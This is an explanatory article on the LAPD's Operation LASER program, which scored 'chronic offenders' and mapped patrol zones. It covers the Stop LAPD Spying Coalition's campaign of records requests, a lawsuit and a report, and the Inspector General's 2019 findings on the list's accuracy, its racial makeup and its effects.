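# The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's campaign against Operation LASER

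## How Operation LASER selected people and places

Operation LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration) was a crime-reduction program that the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) ran from 2011 to 2019. Analysts scored people on their police records and placed the highest scorers in each part of the city on a list of "Chronic Offenders" for officers to look out for and visit. They also mapped past gun crime and marked zones for officers to patrol when they weren't answering calls. Commanders defended the program as a way to concentrate on the few people who commit most crime. Opponents objected that the scores were based partly on police stops, so they would rise fastest in places where police already stopped the most people.

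The LAPD is the third-largest local police force in the United States. When the sociologist Sarah Brayne published a fieldwork study of the department in the *American Sociological Review* in 2017, it had 9,947 sworn officers and covered almost four million people in 21 geographic divisions, known as Areas. The Police Commission, a five-member civilian board, sets the department's policy and oversees it. An Inspector General reviews the department on the Commission's behalf. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition (the Coalition) is a community group that campaigned to abolish LASER. It began in the summer of 2011, according to The Intercept's *L.A. Activists Want to Bring Surveillance Conversation Down to Earth* (2016), and made its base in Skid Row, a poor downtown district. Its co-founder Hamid Khan called that choice crucial in Just Tech's *Police Surveillance in Los Angeles*.

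### Origin and spread

The Smart Policing Initiative, a program of the US Department of Justice's Bureau of Justice Assistance, funded LASER. It paid ten police agencies to try data-based strategies, and each agency had to choose a research partner. The LAPD chose Justice & Security Strategies (JSS), a firm led by Craig Uchida, and research began in 2009. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) lists grants of $499,959 in 2009 and $400,000 in 2014, with about $413,000 of the spending going to JSS. Architecture of Surveillance, a site on which the Coalition describes LAPD programs, reports the total as a single 2009 grant, but the Inspector General's breakdown is more reliable.

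The team picked Newton, an Area of nine square miles and about 150,000 people, for the launch in September 2011. Newton had 44 documented gangs and the third-highest count of gun crimes in the city. The designers' own account, the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *The Los Angeles Smart Policing Initiative*, also cites the newly promoted captain's openness to using data as a reason for the choice. It describes the program as "analogous to laser surgery." Police would diagnose an area, then remove offenders with as little harm as possible to the people around them. The first of the program's five goals was to "extract offenders from specific neighborhoods and areas." Extraction presumably meant arrest, as the Inspector General read it, although later versions of the program relied more on warning people that police were watching. The program's working vocabulary was also medical, with repeat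 offenders called "chronic" and time on patrol called a "dosage."

For more than three years, LASER operated only in Newton. In 2015 the department extended it to 77th Street, Southwest and Southeast after violent crime rose there, and it added four more Areas in each of the next three years. By 2018 the program covered 16 of the 21 Areas, and the last five were due to join in 2019. Some captains had not wanted to take part. In WOSU Public Media's *How Data Analysis Is Driving Policing* (2018), Brayne recalled that captains elsewhere had called the program "a civil liberties nightmare."

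### How a person got onto the list

A small unit called the Crime Intelligence Detail started each Area's list. Newton's first unit had two officers and a crime analyst. Every day the unit read arrest reports, crime reports and field interview cards, which officers fill out when they stop or question someone, whether or not they make an arrest. A card records the person's name, address, appearance, vehicle and any gang affiliation, with space on the back for companions and other intelligence.

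*Chronic Offenders* (2017), a two-page Los Angeles Police Department checklist from October of that year, gives the most detailed instructions for sorting these cards and arrest reports. Analysts were to read the back of each card first, to see whether the activity had a link to violent crime, before turning to the person's details on the front. They also pulled arrest reports that involved violence or guns. From both piles they set aside the "most relevant" for a work-up, a closer search of one person's records. The department left analysts to judge what was relevant, which matters because the score ranked only the people they had already picked out.

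During the work-up, the analyst looked up the person's history in Palantir, commercial software that lets the LAPD search its databases together, and awarded points under five rules. The department changed two of the rules in 2017.

| Factor | Original formula | From 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Gang membership | 5 points | 5 points |
| Parole or probation | 5 points | 5 points |
| Guns | 5 points for any prior arrest with a handgun | 5 points for each incident involving a gun in the last two years |
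| Violent crime | 5 points for any violent crime on record | 5 points for each violent-crime arrest in the last two years |
| Quality police contacts in the last two years | 1 point each | 1 point each |

A hypothetical gang member on probation has an old handgun arrest and an old robbery on his record, and officers have had six quality contacts with him in the past two years. Under the original formula, he scores 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 6 = 26. Under the 2017 rules, the gun arrest and the robbery add nothing if both are more than two years old, so he scores 5 + 5 + 6 = 16. A second hypothetical man, with no gang tie and no probation but two recent arrests for armed robbery, could score higher, at 20, because the checklist has no rule against counting one event as both a violent-crime arrest and a gun incident.

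The original formula capped the four fixed factors at 20 points in total, and any further points had to come from contacts with police, at one point each. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance account, the top person in Newton's early ranking had 31 points and all of the top ten had more than 25. The first must therefore have had at least 11 contacts in two years, and each of the others at least six. These contact points separated people whose records otherwise looked alike. An officer told Brayne that the unit had needed "something to pull them apart," and that this made it worth filling out a card on someone day after day.

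The written guidance did not define a quality contact. Police staff told the Inspector General that the phrase meant a field interview card whose narrative linked the encounter to a gun. The officer whom Brayne interviewed understood it much more loosely. Asked why he stopped people with high scores, he gave the examples of jaywalking one day and a missed turn signal the next, and added, "So that's two points." Brayne concluded that a high score made a stop more likely and the stop then raised the score, creating a loop. The loop would have been weaker if officers everywhere followed the narrow definition. But under the 2017 rules, a contact linked to a gun might also count as an incident involving a gun, worth five more points. The score of 16 for the first invented man leaves out these extra points. If the analyst counted all six of his contacts both ways, his score would be 46.

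The analyst ranked people by their points and selected the top 12. The checklist also called for five to ten "back-ups." Detectives, gang officers and other units then checked that nobody on the list was already in custody or being watched by another unit, and the Area's commanding officer approved the list.

There was no minimum score. A person made the list by outscoring others in the same Area, so the score needed varied with the local level of crime. The hypothetical man's 16 points might leave him well outside the top 12 in an Area with many recent shootings, but could put him near the top in a quiet one, where someone with a single recent arrest and a few contacts might take twelfth place. Arrests did not shorten the list, because analysts reviewed it weekly and replaced anyone in custody with a back-up.

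### The bulletin and what followed

For each listed person, the analyst produced a Chronic Offender Bulletin, a sheet with a booking photograph, name, address, date of birth, nickname, physical description, arrest history, gang affiliation, parole or probation status, vehicles, outstanding warrants and recent police contacts. Supervisors presented the bulletins at roll call, and officers could open them on the computers in their cars. In some Areas, officers also received them through a daily "mission sheet." A reporter for WOSU Public Media watched an officer in the Olympic Area collect one that listed the blocks she should patrol and the names and mug shots of chronic offenders.

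Being on the list did not give police legal grounds to stop someone. In the United States, an officer needs reasonable suspicion to detain a person and probable cause to arrest them, and both depend on specific facts. An advisory for the bulletins, approved by the City Attorney's Office in 2011, stated that the person was "not wanted at this time" and that the contents could not, "without additional specific facts," justify a detention or an arrest. The department's 2017 checklist described the people on the list as "not suspects but persons of interest."

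The same checklist was looser about stops. Officers who saw a listed person "may stop them, do a field interview, and let them go, if appropriate," and according to a later line, such stops should be constitutional and legal "in many situations." The Inspector General objected that stops need a legal basis in all situations. Commanders encouraged officers to look for a legal basis. Deputy Chief Dennis Kato, who helped to expand LASER, told WOSU Public Media that an officer who saw a chronic offender should pay attention to what he was doing and stop him if there was a lawful reason. Police1, a trade site for police, similarly reported that officers were told they had no reasonable cause to stop the people on the bulletins but should at least monitor them. A broken taillight or a rolling stop would justify a traffic stop, so in practice the advisory restrained officers less than its wording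 suggests.

The commanding officer assigned each listed person to a patrol, gang or parole unit, which reported back every two weeks. The department suggested several kinds of follow-up:

- a letter telling the person that police knew about them and did not want them to commit crimes;
- a visit to the home, where officers would talk with whoever answered and might mention services meant to keep people out of trouble;
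- a check for outstanding warrants, or for compliance with the terms of parole or probation;
- a search for guns held by people whom the law bars from owning them.

Officers in the Area that Brayne studied also assigned undercover units to watch some of the people with higher scores every day. One purpose was to catch a crime in progress. Another was to show people that police were watching them, by calling them by name at a first meeting.

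The rules for removing people from the list were much less clear than those for adding them. The department's documents gave little direction on when to remove someone, apart from replacing people in custody. Kato told The Intercept in 2018 that people who "don't get stopped" came off. That condition was hard to meet for people whose names and photographs officers saw at roll call. Police did not notify those they removed, and since the letter was optional, a person could go on and off the list without learning of it. Kato conceded that the system was not ideal.

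### Zones, Anchor Points and dosage

For the place-based part of LASER, analysts mapped several years of violent and gun-related incidents. The software shaded the map by density, from white for an isolated incident through yellow, orange and red to scarlet for a large cluster. The analyst then drew a box, called a LASER Zone, around the densest patches, favoring busy commercial streets. The Area's commanding officer could accept, reject or resize the zone, which was meant to stay in place for at least nine months before anyone reconsidered it. Newton's first five zones were based on data from 2006 to 2011. Four were business corridors along Broadway, Main, Avalon and Central Avenues, and the fifth was a district the city had marked for extra anti-gang resources in 1995. By December 2018 the department had 40 zones.

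Within each zone, detectives and senior patrol officers identified specific places they thought were driving crime, called Anchor Points. They chose them from field experience, without a formula. The department's records list liquor stores, restaurants, parks, supermarkets, metro stations and homeless encampments as Anchor Points. Its materials suggested remedies well beyond patrol, including eviction, conditions on a business's license and changes to a site's physical layout.

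Officers who were not answering radio calls were to spend time in the zones, at the hours when crimes had tended to happen there. The LAPD called this time "dosage". In Newton's first year, officers logged it themselves, and their reports came to about eight extra hours a day across the five hotspots. Later the department relied on automatic vehicle locators, which transmit a car's position every few seconds. The police union had resisted the locators as surveillance of officers, and Brayne found that the department did not switch them on until March 2015, after long negotiations, and then only in Central Bureau. From then on, the time a car spent in a zone could go straight into Palantir, where commanders could compare it with crime figures.

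### What the software did

Palantir's software made LASER much faster to run. Kato recalled having to log in to 19 databases and lay the printouts on his desk to assemble one person's history. With the software, he could see it all on one screen, along with linked phones, cars and addresses. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance account, the time needed to make a bulletin fell from about an hour to between three and five minutes.

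People, not software, chose the names. *The LAPD Has a New Surveillance Formula, Powered by Palantir*, an article in The Appeal, quotes a Palantir spokesperson calling selection "a human-driven process," and the department's checklist supports that description. An analyst decided whom to assess, other officers reviewed the result, and a commander approved it. Police and JSS set the weights for the score by hand. The score was a sum that involved no machine learning and could be calculated on paper from the person's file.

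Over the same years, the LAPD also used PredPol, a commercial product whose algorithm used the type, place and time of past crimes to forecast where new ones were likely. It marked these places as boxes 500 feet on a side, which changed daily. The LAPD used it for car theft and thefts from vehicles. Unlike LASER, it used no data about individuals. Patrol officers often received information from both programs on the same mission sheet, and the Coalition campaigned against both.

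## How the Coalition built its case and forced a review

### An abolitionist group

The Coalition first targeted Suspicious Activity Reporting (SAR), a national program begun in 2008, and turned to LASER later. Under SAR, local police file reports on behavior that might point to planning for terrorism or another crime. Hamid Khan told Just Tech that this could include photographing a building. Before going public, he and other organizers spent six to eight months asking homeless people, day laborers, undocumented immigrants and others what being a suspect meant to them. More than 250 people came to the group's first town hall in Skid Row in 2012, according to LSE's *Stop LAPD Spying Coalition*. The Los Angeles Community Action Network, an anti-poverty organization in the neighborhood, gave the Coalition its base.

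Other critics of SAR wanted criteria that would not single out Muslims. In the Coalition's *Data-Driven Policing*, members recalled concluding that such criteria would only help police watch everyone else they found suspicious. The Coalition wanted the program abolished and took the same position on predictive policing.

The clearest early statement of that position is the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Predictive Policing* (2016), a letter of December 7. The Coalition was answering Upturn, a Washington advocacy group that had surveyed predictive policing across the country and proposed safeguards. Upturn's *Predictive Policing Is Happening Now* lists these as independent testing, data that reflects community priorities, more public engagement, and informed public approval before police deploy a system. The Coalition demanded a ban on new surveillance technology and the abolition of what police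 already had. It also wanted full disclosure, including to the people targeted, reparations for those whose rights police had violated, and the transfer of surveillance money to housing, schools and health.

The two groups agreed that crime data was skewed, but they disagreed about the cause. Testing and better data might fix a bad tool or bad data, but the Coalition thought the problem was policing itself, so it saw nothing to gain from a more accurate system. It objected in particular to giving police public health records and victim surveys because police could use that information against the same communities, even though it might have made their picture of crime less dependent on arrests.

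The letter was thin on local evidence. It discussed PredPol and did not mention LASER, about which little was public.

### The records request and the lawsuit

In May 2017 Coalition members and Skid Row residents met to decide what they wanted to know about LASER. They had one or two articles to go on, according to Jamie Garcia, a registered nurse who led the campaign against predictive policing and described the meeting to Scheer, in *The Disastrous 'War on Terror' Has Come Home*. Khan said that they kept lawyers out of the drafting. Their request under the California Public Records Act, dated May 10, asked for:

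- grant applications, evaluations and internal reports on LASER;
- a list of the divisions using it;
- the criteria for selecting people, and any data on race, age, gender or national origin used in a bulletin;
- the databases that Palantir searched;
- every Chronic Offender Bulletin since the program began.

The department had ten days by law to respond, but it took 27 and then asked for another 14. In July it promised the records by the 29th, but it had sent nothing when the Coalition sued the city on February 13, 2018, according to the Coalition's *Verified CPRA Petition*. The Coalition asked the court to order a proper search and the release of the records.

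The Coalition does not look to courts to remedy police abuses, and Khan has said, "We've had enough lawsuits." But it did sue for documents, and it had reason to expect success. An earlier suit over SAR records had ended in a 2017 settlement. The Coalition's lawyer said in Government Technology's *Activists File Lawsuit Over LAPD's Predictive Policing Program* that the city had to hand over hundreds of records and pay about $30,000 in attorney fees.

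Documents arrived within two weeks of the new filing. Garcia said the department sent them straight to the Coalition, bypassing its lawyer. She also said that in later talks the city attorney's office denied that the LAPD had a Smart Policing Initiative group, and that the Coalition had to send back the department's own reports to prove the group existed.

The main find was the October 2017 checklist, which contained a revised scoring formula; the original was already public. According to a slide presentation, officers were to measure success by asking themselves how many chronic offenders had been arrested in the previous two weeks and what their plans were for the "outstanding offenders." Garcia argued that such targets could push officers into unfounded arrests. Brayne told The Appeal that officers had too many high scorers to deal with. That makes it less likely that they needed to invent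 offenders, but it does not remove the pressure to arrest those on the list.

The Intercept reported that another document, about choosing LASER Zones, prompted analysts to consider what people in a neighborhood were doing, with examples ranging from dealing drugs on a corner to talking with neighbors or playing chess in the park. The zones were based mainly on maps of past gun crime, but under this guidance, impressions of ordinary street life could also influence the choice.

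In May 2018 the Coalition was still waiting for records on funding and data sources. By the time Garcia spoke to Scheer, the dispute had narrowed to the bulletins. The Coalition argued that people had a right to know whether they were on the list, and the city would not release it. But full release would have exposed the photographs and addresses of people whom police were not seeking for a crime. Notifying people privately would have avoided that.

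The court set a date in August 2019, four months after LASER ended. No ruling or settlement has come to light. In a later statement, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition credited its first two records suits with helping to reveal police surveillance tactics, but gave no outcome for the dispute over the bulletins.

### "Before the Bullet Hits the Body"

On May 8, 2018, the Coalition published its findings as *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*, which combined the released documents with police statistics, focus groups and a survey. According to the summary in Community Resource Hub's *Before the Bullet Hits the Body* (2018), the Coalition regarded policing as violent by design, so it did not seek more "transparency" or "oversight."

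The title reflects the report's most serious claim, that these programs create the conditions for police shootings. The argument is that officers are more ready to shoot when they enter a zone already marked as dangerous. Khan later cited Grechario Mack, whom police killed in a Crenshaw shopping mall that Khan said was a LASER Zone. Even if he was right about the mall, that would not show that the officers knew of the designation or acted on it.

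The police statistics covered 484,000 pedestrian stops and 387,000 arrests between July 2012 and June 2014. Courthouse News set them beside each group's share of the city's population:

| Group | Share of population | Share of pedestrian stops | Share of arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 9% | 33% | 28% |
| Latino | 47% | 46% | 44% |
| White | 30% | 17% | 18% |

Relative to population, officers stopped Black residents about six and a half times as often as white residents. The Latino share of stops roughly matched the Latino share of the population, so the citywide figures support the Coalition's claim about Black residents much better than its claim about "Black and Brown" residents together. The figures are also weak evidence of LASER's own effect, because the program was then running only in Newton. They do show that the records analysts later drew on were uneven.

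In the focus groups, people from heavily policed areas described constant surveillance. One compared counting police to counting "how many times do I see a bird in the day." Another felt that officers "already know who you are by the time they stop you." That fits Operation LASER, in which officers studied names and photographs at roll call, but the speaker could not know whether a bulletin was the reason.

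The survey is harder to use. Of about 300 respondents, 76 percent said police never stopped them, while 2 percent reported 11 to 30 stops a week, or more. The respondents came from a range of neighborhoods, races and ages, but they were not necessarily chosen at random. The 2 percent also represents only about six people, and even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true figure of about 1 to 4 percent.

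The survey result can't be projected onto the city. Two percent of four million residents is 80,000 people, and at 11 stops a week each, they would account for 880,000 stops every week. The police data in the same report has 484,000 pedestrian stops in two years. Adding traffic stops and excluding children from the population would not close the gap. Either the survey reached an unusual group, or some respondents counted encounters that police would not record as stops. The survey is decent evidence that a few people felt police stopped them constantly while most had no contact. It can't establish how many such people there were, or whether LASER was the cause, since police did not routinely tell people they were on a list.

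### The feedback loop

The report's central argument was that LASER formed a "racist feedback loop." It runs in four steps.

1. Police records reflect where police look. Officers who stop many people on one street fill out many field interview cards there, while the same behavior on a quieter street leaves no trace. A focus-group member made the point with Crenshaw: if police search only Black people there, that is where they will find something.
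2. The score draws on those records, both in the choice of whom to assess and in the points.
3. Listing invites more contact, through stops, home visits and warrant checks.
4. That contact creates new records, which can raise the score at the next review and make the original choice look correct.

Brayne had described much the same loop for individuals. The Coalition extended it to whole neighborhoods, where the argument is weaker in one respect because analysts ranked people only against others in the same Area. If police stop everyone in an Area twice as often, all the scores there tend to rise and the order may hardly change. To bias the ranking, officers would have to stop some residents of an Area more than others who behave the same way. The zone maps also relied partly on victims' and witnesses' reports of shootings and robberies, which depend less on where police are looking than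 field interview cards do.

The checklist awards no points for race, and the usual reply to the charge of racism was that race was not an input. But race can still affect a person's score if it affects how often officers stop them. If two men in the same Area have identical records, except that one has eight qualifying contacts with officers and the other has two, the first man scores six points more. That difference is larger than the number of points given for gang membership.

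Gang membership raised a similar problem. Gloria Gonzalez of the Youth Justice Coalition, which campaigns against discrimination in the justice system, objected at a rally outside police headquarters that the historical data included arrests under gang injunctions. These are court orders that restrict what alleged gang members may do. That March, a federal judge had barred the city from enforcing nearly all its remaining injunctions because the people under them had not had a chance to contest them in court.

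An LAPD officer told Brayne that police could not target people by race and did not want to seem to be building a "gang depository." The points system was meant to "make sure everything is right on the front end." So the department left race out of the formula partly to guard against criticism, and its absence tells us little about who ended up on the list.

A second reply, which police staff later gave, is that only gun-linked contacts counted. If so, the simplest version of the loop would not work. But the checklist describes contacts only as "primarily" field interviews, and the officer Brayne interviewed did not follow the narrow definition.

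A sample work-up that The Appeal found online also casts doubt on the narrow definition. It describes a man whom officers had stopped twice in one day on four occasions within six weeks. The Appeal wrote that all of these stops would count toward his score. If so, they were worth eight points, and he is unlikely to have been involved in eight gun incidents in six weeks and remained free. The work-up illustrates how heavy policing could produce a high score, but it dates from just before LASER began, so it is not evidence that being listed led to the stops.

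Even under a strict gun rule, police contact could still have counted against a person in other ways. Any stop could yield a card for the analyst to read when choosing people to assess, and a home visit could turn up a warrant or a gun. Deputy Chief Kato said that removal from the list also depended on officers not stopping the person, so avoiding crime was not enough. Brayne put the required period at two years without police contact.

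The loop was therefore possible under the written rules, and likely wherever officers counted contacts loosely. How often it happened depended on officers finding and stopping the people they listed, and the Inspector General later reported that most of those people had few or no contacts with police.

### The hearing and the vote

The Coalition took the report to the Police Commission. At a rally before the Commission's meeting, it called on the department to dismantle LASER and PredPol. It also demanded the locations of the hotspots, the number of police shootings in them, and an explanation of how people could contest a listing. Members then went into the meeting, where several were removed for disrupting it. Police said they arrested two people.

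On July 24, 2018, the Commission held a special meeting on data-driven policing at City Hall. The Inspector General's office, the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California, the Coalition and police commanders gave presentations, and the public could comment. Coalition members held signs reading "Crime Data is Racist" and "Data Driven Evidence Based Policing: Pseudoscience." Resist, a foundation that funded the Coalition, reported in *LAPD Officials Defend Predictive Policing as Activists Call for its End* (2018) that Garcia told the meeting data "is a weapon." The Coalition later claimed in Black Agenda Report that its organizing had secured the country's first public hearings on data-driven policing.

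During the campaign, the LAPD argued that concentrating on chronic offenders lowered crime while disturbing few other people. It cited a 56 percent fall in homicides in one LASER area between 2011 and 2012, but its report could not separate the effect of the bulletins from other causes. The Coalition wrote in *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform*, published by the LPE Project, that police also cited an endorsement by the Vera Institute, a criminal justice nonprofit. Vera had published that endorsement jointly with the Bureau of Justice Assistance, the agency that funded LASER, so it was hardly independent.

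The Coalition also wanted the Inspector General to audit both programs. Its MoveOn petition, *LAPD Must Rescind Predictive Policing programs PredPol and Operation LASER Immediately!*, demanded immediate abolition and, in the next line, an audit "to expose the human rights violations of our communities." That purpose largely explains why the Coalition sought an audit despite its contempt for oversight. The Inspector General could examine the database of listed people, which the Coalition had failed to obtain through its records request. The group had used official findings this way before. Its 2016 letter to Upturn cited an Inspector General's audit of SAR, which found that over 30 percent of the reports sent to a regional intelligence center concerned Black people. The Coalition also attended Commission meetings every week to protest and gather information, while insisting that the institution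 should not exist.

The demand for a way to contest listings is harder to reconcile with abolition, because the Coalition accused reformers of using such safeguards to prolong bad programs. An appeals process would have helped people already on the list, but it would also have given the department a concession it could offer instead of ending LASER.

On August 14 the commissioners voted unanimously for a review. Shane Murphy Goldsmith, who introduced the motion, said the review would examine how effective the programs were and how they affected communities of color, according to Courthouse News' *LAPD Officials Promise Review of Tech-Based Policing Methods*. The article listed the programs under review as LASER, PredPol and SAR. The Inspector General named ELUCD, a platform for surveying public opinion of the police, as the third program instead of SAR, and his office examined ELUCD.

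The Commission also approved a motion by Cynthia McClain-Hill to review and modify the bulletins. She told her colleagues she was "of the mind that they should be discontinued." Khan said at the same meeting that anything less than dismantling the programs would be "smoke and mirrors." The Inspector General, Mark P. Smith, was due to report in January 2019.

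## What the Inspector General and earlier studies found

Inspector General Mark P. Smith presented his findings to the Los Angeles Police Commission on March 12, 2019, two months later than planned. His office analyzed the database of listed people, read the department's guidance, collected Chronic Offender Bulletins, and examined Palantir's records of police time and crime in the zones. Staff visited eight Areas, two in each of the city's four police bureaus. They also checked the files of 101 listed people in detail, taking up to five from each Area, the two with the highest scores and the three with the lowest. The sample was good for finding errors at the extremes but did not represent the whole list.

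The department created the database in 2017 and did not transfer all earlier records to it. When the department suspended the program in August 2018, the database listed 637 people, 234 of them marked active. Staff changed a person's status by ticking a box, without entering a date, so the Inspector General could not tell how long anyone had been on the list.

### Who was on the list

The eight Areas chose people in different ways. Five accepted informal referrals from officers, and two ignored the points system. Three listed people whose only arrests were for property crimes. The database also contained people from five Areas that had not yet joined LASER.

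In all, 112 people had zero points. Shakeer Rahman, a lawyer and organizer with the Coalition, wrote in *Police Technology and the Danger of Reform* (2022) that a fifth of those targeted had "zero past arrests," citing the page of the review that reports the zero scores. The Coalition's essay for the LPE Project went further, claiming that a fifth had no prior arrests or police contact. But the Inspector General attributed the zeros to Areas that did not assign points, so a zero is not evidence of a clean record, though it does mean that the department had no score to justify the listing.

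Only 255 of the 637 records broke the score down by category. Of those 255 people, 34 had no violent-crime arrests and 78 had one, together 44 percent of the group. About half had no gun arrests. Press accounts left out that the 44 percent covered only these 255 people, and Techdirt's *LAPD Watchdog Says Department's Data-Based Policing Is Producing Nothing But Wasted Time* (2019) applied it to chronic offenders in general.

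These figures may also understate people's histories, because Smith's staff calculated the number of arrests by dividing the points by five, and the 2017 rules gave no points for arrests more than two years old. Still, many people on a list meant for the most active violent offenders had little recent violence counted against them.

In the same 255 records, most people had fewer than five of the disputed "quality police contacts," so the feedback loop the Coalition described could have added only a few points to their scores. But several had between 20 and 45. Forty-five encounters linked to guns in two years would be almost two a month, which is hard to believe of someone who remained free, so some analysts were probably counting ordinary stops.

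The department's guidance left the Areas to decide which crimes were violent, whether possessing a gun counted as using one, how to establish gang membership, and what to do about arrests that prosecutors had rejected. In the 101 files, the Inspector General found people who were already in custody, people with only nonviolent arrests, and scores that were missing, too high or too low. The Areas supplied no bulletin for 42 of the 101.

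Sixteen Areas supplied bulletins, and nine of them used the approved format, which warned that a listing did not justify a stop. One Area's bulletins advised officers to stop the person, and later versions told them to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so." Newton, where LASER began, submitted four bulletins and reported that it had given none of them to officers.

The program's developers had evidence about the score itself by 2013. *Smart Policing in Los Angeles* (Gamero and Swatt 2013), a slide presentation, reported on the first 125 people ranked in Newton. By June 2012, police had arrested 60 of the 88 people who scored 15 or more (68 percent) and 27 of the 37 who scored lower (73 percent). With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance. But if the score identified the people most likely to offend, the higher scorers should have been arrested at a higher rate, especially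 since officers made the top ten their main targets. However, analysts had already selected everyone in the comparison, so the score might have distinguished these people from the general population while failing to rank them against each other.

Arrests are a poor test of the program. LASER aimed to get listed people arrested, and officers looking for someone may find an outstanding warrant or a parole violation. The slides did not list the offenses or compare the listed people with similar people whom police left alone. The Bureau of Justice Assistance account nonetheless reported the 70 percent arrest rate alongside its description of the program. The Inspector General pointed out that an arrest is a success if the goal is to remove offenders but a failure if the goal is to deter them, and that LASER had pursued both goals.

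The Newton evaluations did not test whether LASER's formula improved on police judgment, but a better test was possible. The National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the proceedings of an expert workshop, describes one from Philadelphia, where Jerry Ratcliffe and George Kikuchi compared an algorithm with officers and analysts at identifying people at high risk of violent crime. The algorithm did significantly better, which suggests that a formula can improve on police judgment.

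### What happened to listed people

The database contained 2,250 updates on the 637 people. Almost 30 percent of the people had no updates and another 18 percent had one, while 14 people had between 20 and 34 each. The Inspector General's staff read and classified every update.

| Type of entry | Share of entries | What the entries showed |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 34% | Usually unclear whether LASER led to it |
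| Compliance check or other attempt at contact | 20% | Officers could not find the person about 70% of the time |
| Traffic or pedestrian stop | 14% | Usually unclear whether LASER led to it |
| News of a court case, release or death | 10% | Information only |
| Attempted surveillance | 9% | Officers could not find the person about 71% of the time |
| Official letter | 7% | Police notified the person |

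Officers attempted contact about 450 times (20 percent of 2,250) and found the person no more than about 135 times. Even among the 14 people with the most entries, the Inspector General could attribute only 12 in-person contacts to LASER. He concluded that the program's direct impact on most people seemed "somewhat limited in scope."

That conclusion offers limited reassurance because Smith's staff could not tell, for about half of the entries, whether LASER had led to the contact. Most of these uncertain entries were arrests and stops, the contacts with the most serious consequences. The number of confirmed contacts is therefore a minimum, and the true number could be much higher, or most of the arrests and stops could have happened without the program.

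The staff also searched for complaints and uses of force involving the 637 people. They found one complaint that appeared to arise from a listing and seven more whose cause they could not determine. One lower-level use of force appeared to be connected to LASER, but none of the most serious uses of force did. The number of complaints is a poor measure of harm, because four of the eight Areas sent no letters, and people who did not know they were listed could not complain about it.

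MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime* reports that Jamie Garcia was disappointed that the review did not address the program's effect on human and civil rights. Smith's staff had interviewed police personnel and reviewed public comments, but their method did not include interviews with listed people. Although the staff could count officers' visits to a home, they could not learn how the visits affected the people living there.

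The Inspector General's search for uses of force also could not settle the Coalition's claims about police shootings, because it covered only force against people in the database. The Coalition wrote in an essay for the LPE Project that police killed six men and boys in or around LASER Zones during six months of 2016. Those deaths do not show that the zones made shootings more likely, since the department had drawn the zones around places with the most gun crime.

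### The racial makeup of the list

The database did not record race, so the Inspector General's staff looked it up for each active person. They compared the result with 82,808 arrests for Part I violent crime (homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault) from 2012 to 2018. The population shares below are the ones Courthouse News used for the Coalition's report.

| Group | Active listings | Violent-crime arrests | City population |
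|---|---|---|---|
| Latino | 53% | 49% | 47% |
| Black | 31% | 34% | 9% |
| White | 15% | 12% | 30% |

The list's racial makeup closely resembled that of arrests, but Black residents' share of the list was more than three times their share of the population. Which comparison matters depends on how far one trusts arrest data. If police arrest Black residents more readily than others for the same conduct, that bias would affect both the list and the arrest data, and the two would match. Coalition members argued at the March meeting that parole and gang records worked as "proxy" data for race, according to MyNewsLA.

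The population is a poor benchmark too, because violent crime is not spread evenly across it. In a later dispute over arrests in general, LAPD's *City Controller's Report* (2023), a press statement, said that Black residents were 8 percent of the city and 24 percent of its violent-crime victims. ABC7's *LAPD challenges report suggesting racial disparity in arrest numbers* reported that the department also said Black people were the reported offenders in 41 percent of violent crime. Crime reports depend less than arrests do on where police patrol. Compared with the share of reported offenders, a list that was 31 percent Black would not appear to overrepresent Black people. But the figures came years after LASER, and they cannot show whether police chose the right individuals.

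Because every Area had 12 places to fill, quieter Areas had a larger share of the list than of the city's violent crime. Black residents could have been overrepresented within individual Areas even though the citywide totals matched. An Area-by-Area comparison would show whether they were, but the review did not include one.

The Coalition's 2021 report, *Automating Banishment*, claims that nearly half of the people targeted were Black, and Rahman took the figure from there. The Inspector General found that 31 percent of the people with active listings were Black. He did not look up the race of the 403 inactive people, but well over half of them would have to be Black to bring the whole database close to 50 percent. The official review does not support the Coalition's figure, though the Coalition may have used different records.

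### What happened in the marked places

The Coalition also alleged that LASER pushed people out of their homes. Its petition, *The LAPD Must Rescind Predictive Policing programs PredPol & Operation LASER Immediately!*, claimed that police evicted families in the zones and served abatement notices, which order owners to end a nuisance. Black Agenda Report's *Automating Banishment* (2022), the introduction to the Coalition's later report, described data-driven policing as a means of "banishment" that served landlords and developers.

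The department's suggested remedies for Anchor Points included eviction and abatement, but the Inspector General found that these generally did not appear among the 766 activities officers recorded there. The most common activities were directed patrols (39 percent) and foot patrols (35 percent). Officers contacted a manager or owner in 14 percent of entries, mostly to give advice, offer help or ask for information. Police recorded 82 arrests, though it was usually unclear whether LASER had led to them.

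The Inspector General described the vast majority of Anchor Points as commercial and saw no sign that police were targeting residences. But only about two-thirds of the 77 places on his own list were businesses, shopping areas or parking lots. A dozen were parks, and the list also included an apartment, three shelters and two homeless encampments, all places where people lived.

The records therefore do not show that police routinely used eviction. They are not conclusive, because officers may not have entered evictions by landlords or other city offices in the database. In April 2019, the Coalition was still seeking records through its lawsuit on how the zones affected residents and homeowners (Los Angeles Times, 2019).

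Architecture of Surveillance's *Operation LASER* describes pre-emptive stops, license-plate scans, helicopter patrols and social media monitoring in the zones. The review's vehicle data, a rough measure of police activity there, showed an average of 4.6 hours of in-service police time per zone per day in 2018. The largest part of that time went to answering calls. Stops, extra patrols and other activity officers started themselves took about 30 minutes per zone per day, with a little more than one event in each zone daily, or over 14,600 a year across the 40 zones. The figures leave out whatever officers did without a car present, so they cannot rule out the other forms of surveillance.

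### Whether violence fell

The evidence that LASER worked came mainly from Newton. The Bureau of Justice Assistance account used an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend in crime before a program and tests whether it changes afterward. The data ran from January 2006 to June 2012, ending ten months after the launch. Part I violent crime fell by an additional 5.4 crimes a month, and homicide and robbery also fell significantly. Gun crime, which the program was meant to reduce, did not change significantly.

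The researchers called this "strong evidence" that LASER caused the decline because similar models for 18 other Areas did not show the same pattern. In a footnote, they acknowledged four similar trends elsewhere but dismissed them as statistical artifacts.

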